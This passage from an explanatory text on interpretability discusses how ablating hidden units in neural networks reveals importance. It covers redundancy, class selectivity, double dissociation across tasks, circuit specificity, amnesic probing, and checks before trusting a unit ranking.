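The unit in layer 14 can support most of the prediction on its own, but the others can replace it. A single-unit ranking would therefore score all six near zero, even though the prediction depends on them as a group. Some pairs preserve the prediction much better than others, so the units are not interchangeable.

By contrast, removing one particular unit from a community of seven that copies names from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The experimenters had already erased most other hidden units in the same layers, so removing it might do less damage in the intact model, where some of those units could act as backups.

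These examples do not show how common either pattern is. Shilov and colleagues found communities that could account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with about 3% for shuffled communities. They published subset tests for only four communities, using prompts on which the whole community was already known to matter.

### How this fits with catastrophic units

Erasing a few units can disable a language model, even though most units have no measurable effect when erased alone. The two findings concern different parts of the importance ranking and, in most cases, different kinds of erasure. Qin and colleagues searched for the most damaging set of units and erased the whole set together, while Mishra's median describes the effect of erasing a typical unit alone.

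Both studies examined DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Qin and colleagues found that zeroing 23 units multiplied its perplexity by 21, which is a 3.0-nat rise in loss. The model has 250,880 hidden units, and Mishra's 50 groups could include at most 5,000 of them, or 2%, so the groups could easily have missed a few exceptional units. Mishra also did not test block outputs, which made up most of the critical units Qin and colleagues found.

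Even the critical units are partly redundant. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France while erasing its three critical units one after another, keeping the earlier ones erased. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after the first erasure, 0.46 after the second and 0.000005 after the third. The second erasure added 0.48 nats to the loss and the third added 11.4.

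Much of the apparent conflict therefore arises because functions differ in how many units they can lose and still work. The model could still name Paris without two of its three critical units, and the "an" community still works after losing any one of its six. The copying community, at least in the reduced network, fails without its decisive unit. Single-unit ablation reliably detects only this last kind of dependence, where removing one unit is enough to break the function.

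### Checks before trusting a ranking

An experimenter can run the following checks on any of the networks discussed so far. The first two come before the ranking because they determine whether there is anything to rank.

1. Look at the intact network's loss on the tokens to be scored. If it is already close to zero, score other tokens, such as those in the reasoning.
2. Run several sham perturbations to find the noise floor, and do not rank units whose scores fall below it.
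3. Rank the units separately on two halves of the examples. Compare the top ten as well as the whole list. If the halves disagree, use more examples or score larger groups until they agree. Mishra required a correlation of 0.7.
4. Erase the lowest-ranked half of each layer in one go. If the loss barely rises, the network can do without those units. If it rises far more than their single scores add up to, many of them were covering for each other.
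5. Erase the top-ranked units together and compare the damage with that from several random groups of the same size in the same layers.
6. Keep the top-ranked units erased and score the remaining units again. Any unit that climbs sharply is a candidate backup, and its original low score should not count as evidence that the network never uses it.

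## Judging whether an important unit serves the function it seems to serve

Even when a unit's high score has survived these checks, the fact that erasing it harms a task does not by itself show that the unit computes that task. For example, a unit computes part of speech if its activation varies with the word's category and later layers use this variation to choose the tag. If erasing a unit harms part-of-speech tagging, it follows that the unit does this only if erasing units that don't compute part of speech would leave tagging unharmed.

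Even in a machine that people designed and fully understand, a part whose removal stops only one function may not serve that function specifically. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Nearly half of the removals changed nothing, and nearly half stopped all three games. Some removals stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong.

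These transistors carry out small general steps, such as adding two binary digits, and the chip is older than Donkey Kong, so it would be wrong to infer, as above, that they are specialised for that game. Donkey Kong needed a step that the other two games happened not to need. A network's units, unlike a chip's transistors, are adjusted to its tasks during training, so some may be specialised. But with only three games to test on, removing a specialised part would have the same visible effect as removing a general part that only one of the games uses.

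### Four ways the inference fails

The unit may supply something general that T also needs, such as the overall scale of the activations, a constant bias or a preference for common words. Outlier dimensions in language models seem to play this kind of role. A general unit can still look specialised. Suppose that erasing a unit halves every logit. The loss rises by 0.186 nats on a task where the logit for the correct answer is 2, but by only 0.018 nats on a task where it is 8. The unit looks about ten times as important in the first task, although it does the same thing in both.

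The damage may also come from the abnormal value that later layers receive. The verb unit from the earlier example distinguishes verbs from nouns, and setting it to its mean harms the recognition of both equally. Setting it to zero harms only the recognition of verbs, so an experimenter who tried only zero might wrongly conclude that the unit serves only verbs.

A unit may represent several unrelated features, or one feature that several tasks share. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, describe a feature map in an image classifier that responds to trade signs on a white background. Erasing it made the classifier much worse at recognizing ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Someone who tested it only on vehicles might have mistaken it for a vehicle detector.

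A low score also does not rule out that a unit computes T, because other parts of the network can compensate when the unit is ablated.

### The dispute over selective units

An obvious way to guess a unit's function is to look at what it responds to. Morcos and colleagues measured this with a class selectivity index borrowed from neuroscience,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean activation over all other classes. A feature map that averages 0.9 on bedrooms and 0.1 on everything else has an index of 0.8. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

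Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks depend most on their selective units by comparing each unit's selectivity with the rise in test loss after its ablation. The rank correlation was only 0.095 in the network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, where ablating many highly selective units barely changed the loss. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective feature maps tended to raise the loss less. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective feature maps did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

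In the CIFAR-10 network, selectivity rose with depth while the damage from ablation fell, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage even if the two were unrelated within each layer. Morcos and colleagues therefore also looked at each layer separately. Most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers, where selectivity is highest, showed no relationship.

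The index also gives a low value to a unit with a little information about every class. Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which counts that information, and got similar results. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, and that studying networks through their most selective units may mislead researchers. They did not test selectivity for simpler features, such as curves or textures.

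#### Damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues replied that accuracy averaged over all classes is the wrong measure. They trained AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, to recognise 365 kinds of place, then erased single maps in it. Erasing a map that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Erasing a map that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

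If accuracy on one of 365 classes falls by 23 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 points. Specialised units therefore look unimportant in any measure that averages over classes, including the test loss that Morcos and colleagues used. For more than half the maps in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, erasing that map alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

The largest accuracy drop among 365 classes will be sizeable even from noise alone. Suppose that erasing a map switches a random 2% of images from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class, so a class's accuracy would change with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the worst class would fall by about 4 points. Drops of 15 or 23 points are far larger than that. In the ImageNet version, with 1,000 classes of 50 images each, the same calculation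 gives a worst drop of about 9 points, so a 10-point drop there is much weaker evidence of a real effect.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a control for part of this problem. They rotated the layer's activations at random, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero, and reversed the rotation. Erasing these random directions did less damage to the worst-hit class than erasing single units did, so the concentration of damage on a few classes is a property of the units.

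The more selective a map was, the more ablating it damaged the worst-hit class. Predicting which class that would be was harder. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on three networks to predict it from each map's selectivity for every class, then tested the classifier on two other networks. It was right 38% of the time, which is far better than chance with 365 classes but still wrong for most maps. Knowing what a unit responds to therefore helps in choosing what to test, but the test is still necessary.

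#### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected that ablation cannot show whether a trained network needed to learn selective units, or whether it would have done better had it not learned them.

To find out, Leavitt and Morcos added the selectivity index to the loss that training minimises:

training loss = −ln P − α × (mean selectivity).

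A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. The results come from 20 networks trained at each setting. In an 18-layer residual network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the mild penalty that worked best lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. In a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of about 20 with accuracy dropping only about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in both networks.

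Under the penalty, selectivity could shift from single units to combinations of units instead of disappearing. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, so it had not simply shifted. In the last two convolutional layers, however, this maximum stayed almost the same however strong the penalty was. Class information in these layers had apparently moved out of single units but was still easy to recover from several units together.

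These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, because one trained network can depend on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms while another of the same design recognises them without one. Similarly, some taggers relied on GloVe's dimension 31 and others did not. Leavitt and Morcos tested only convolutional image classifiers, so their conclusion may not hold for language models.

### Double dissociation across many tasks

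As the bed unit suggests, measuring the damage on many tasks is a better test than a single score, because it shows whether the damage is confined to the expected tasks. If erasing one group of units lowers accuracy by 20 points on grammar and 1 point on arithmetic, grammar might just be the more fragile task, which almost any damage would hurt more. But if erasing another group lowers arithmetic by 15 points and grammar by 2, differences in fragility cannot explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

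In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". For each task, they used gradients to select the top 0.1% of hidden units, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model. Then, while the model worked on a problem from a different task, they replaced those units' activations with the values the units had on the other problem in that pair.

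The table gives the average fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain and on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the erased units | Tasks in the domain | Fall within the domain (%) | Fall in other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 46 | 25.9 | 2.5 |

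The contrast holds in both directions for every domain, which is strong evidence against a simple difference in fragility. The overall figure of 25.9% is less representative, because 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs come from formal reasoning. Weighting the four domains equally lowers it to 19.1%. The effect is weakest for social reasoning, with a fall of less than 8% on its own tasks.

Swapping activations between the two problems in a pair is a more specific test than zero ablation. A unit that supplies a constant bias has the same activation for both problems, so the swap doesn't change it and it cannot produce a false positive. But the swap also cannot reveal general support a unit gives to tasks in other domains. Han and colleagues report similar results when they replaced activations with zero or the mean, which makes it less likely that they missed much of this support.

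Tasks in the same domain also resemble each other in ways unrelated to reasoning. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template, and social problems all mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can process such words but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This is evidence that shared vocabulary is not enough to produce the pattern, although GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other models.

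This double dissociation supports the claim that a model uses largely different units for, say, grammar and arithmetic. It does not show what any one of the thousand or more units in a set does, or that the network itself divides tasks into these categories. In the microprocessor, removing one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong and removing another stopped only Space Invaders. That is a perfect double dissociation, yet the chip has no parts dedicated to either game. Such an accident is much less likely with 46 tasks than with three games, because the ablation has to impair several different tasks in a domain at once.

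### Necessity and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, turned two parts of this reasoning into separate measurements. They studied circuits, meaning sets of parts that a ranking method picks out as responsible for a task. A circuit is necessary if erasing it does more damage than erasing random parts of the same number and type:

necessity = (accuracy without random parts − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy.

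A circuit's specificity gap is the fall in accuracy on its own task when it is erased, minus the average fall on that task when the circuits for other tasks are erased. Suppose a model gets 80% of additions right. Its accuracy is 20% without the addition circuit, 70% without random parts, and 25% on average without the circuits for other tasks. The addition circuit's necessity is high, at (70 − 20)/80, or 0.63, but its specificity gap is only 60 − 55 = 5 points, because erasing a circuit for another task does nearly as much damage on average.

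Li and Subramani found roughly this pattern when the parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. They tested five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, school science questions and the name-completion task from earlier sections. Most circuits were necessary, but the average specificity gap was 0.7 points with one ranking method and 5.4 with another. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them feed-forward blocks. One of the three shared attention heads sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a behavior that is not very specific to any task.

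When the parts were single hidden units, the average gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. This agrees with the results of Han and colleagues, who also worked with hidden units. The main conclusions held when Li and Subramani replaced values with the mean instead of zero. Name completion was an exception, since erasing its hidden units left accuracy unchanged. In GPT-2, attention heads carry out much of the computation for that task, and the same may be true here.

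A specific set of units can still be a poor description of how a model performs a task. Li and Subramani found the top 10% of hidden units for each example, then kept those that appeared for at least half of the examples. On average, only about 4% of the units found for an example belonged to this common set. The two ranking methods also chose mostly different units, with an overlap of 0.16, where 1 means identical sets. Passing both tests therefore supports the claim that the model needs this set more for one task than for the other tasks tested. Other sets might pass equally well, and the gap might shrink if a closely related task were added to the comparison.

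Gaps for individual tasks are also less reliable than the average, because circuits differ in size. An unusually large circuit may look specific to its task only because erasing more units does more damage. Averaging over all tasks cancels simple size effects, because each circuit counts equally as its own task's circuit and as another task's.

### Erasing a property instead of a unit

If several units share a feature, or one unit carries several features, no choice of units will remove exactly one feature. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore erase a property from the whole layer. They train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the layer's activations. They remove the directions the classifier relies on, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing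 the most common label. They then run the rest of the network on the altered activations and measure the damage.

Removing hundreds of directions would harm any network, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows their results for the last layer of BERT when the word to be predicted is visible in the input. The intact model predicts 94% of words correctly in this setting.

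| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property (%) | Word accuracy without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
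| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase 85% of the time, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with the damage caused by removal, although six properties are too few to measure a correlation well. Probing alone would have been misleading about what the last layer uses.

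The result for part of speech is convincing because removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. Removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's hidden state, which destroys almost everything, and removing random directions did nearly as much harm. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell to 4.7% in both cases, so there is no evidence from this test that BERT uses grammatical relations in particular. With the word hidden, removing the ends of phrases also did slightly more harm than removing random directions (56.2% accuracy against 57.3%), so the finding that BERT ignores phrase boundaries depends partly on whether the word is hidden.

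Properties also overlap, so removing one can remove part of another. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the altered network and retrained its final step. Accuracy for part of speech recovered almost fully or rose above its original level. Accuracy for grammatical relations reached only 73.8%, which means the procedure had removed other useful information too.

When both controls give the expected results, amnesic probing supports the claim that later computation uses the property, or something closely tied to it, at that layer. It does not show which units carry the property. It also removes only what a linear classifier can find, so if removing a property does no harm, the property may still be present in a nonlinear form, or an earlier layer may already have used it.

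### Changing a unit's value and predicting the result

Erasing a unit can show only that something goes wrong without it. A claim about the unit's function should also predict how the output changes when the unit takes another value. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, call for hypotheses of this form, which predict that changing one part of a representation will change a specified part of the output. They cite earlier work by David Bau and colleagues on image-generating networks, where changing certain groups of units controls whether objects such as windows or people appear.

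The verb unit, for example, has an activation of 4.5 for verbs and 3.5 for nouns. If it carries the distinction between verbs and nouns, raising its activation on a noun from 3.5 to 4 should raise the probability of "verb" from 0.27 to 0.50, and raising it to 4.5 should give a probability of 0.73. If the unit instead controlled the scale of the logits, changing its activation would make every answer more certain or every answer less certain, whichever label was right.

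This test alone cannot distinguish a unit that detects verbs from one that supplies a constant preference for the label "verb", because raising the value of either would make "verb" more likely for every word. Copying the unit's value from a verb to a noun can distinguish them. If the unit is a detector, the copy changes the tagger's output, because a detector's value normally changes with the word. The copy has no effect if the unit's value is constant.

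Leavitt and Morcos also show how to make a falsifiable prediction. If a network needs single units that respond to curves, erasing such a unit should harm recognition of round objects in proportion to the unit's selectivity. If the network relies instead on curve information spread over many units, erasing the corresponding direction should do more damage than erasing any one of them. Stating both predictions before the experiment keeps the experimenter from treating whatever damage occurs as confirmation.

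A successful prediction supports the claim that the unit's value controls the behaviour in the stated way over the range of values and inputs tested, but it does not show that the network normally depends on the unit. For example, Leavitt and Morcos mention a well-known unit in a recurrent language model that tracks whether a review is positive or negative. When Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest erased it, the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed. A unit can therefore carry the information its name suggests even if the network can also get it in other ways.
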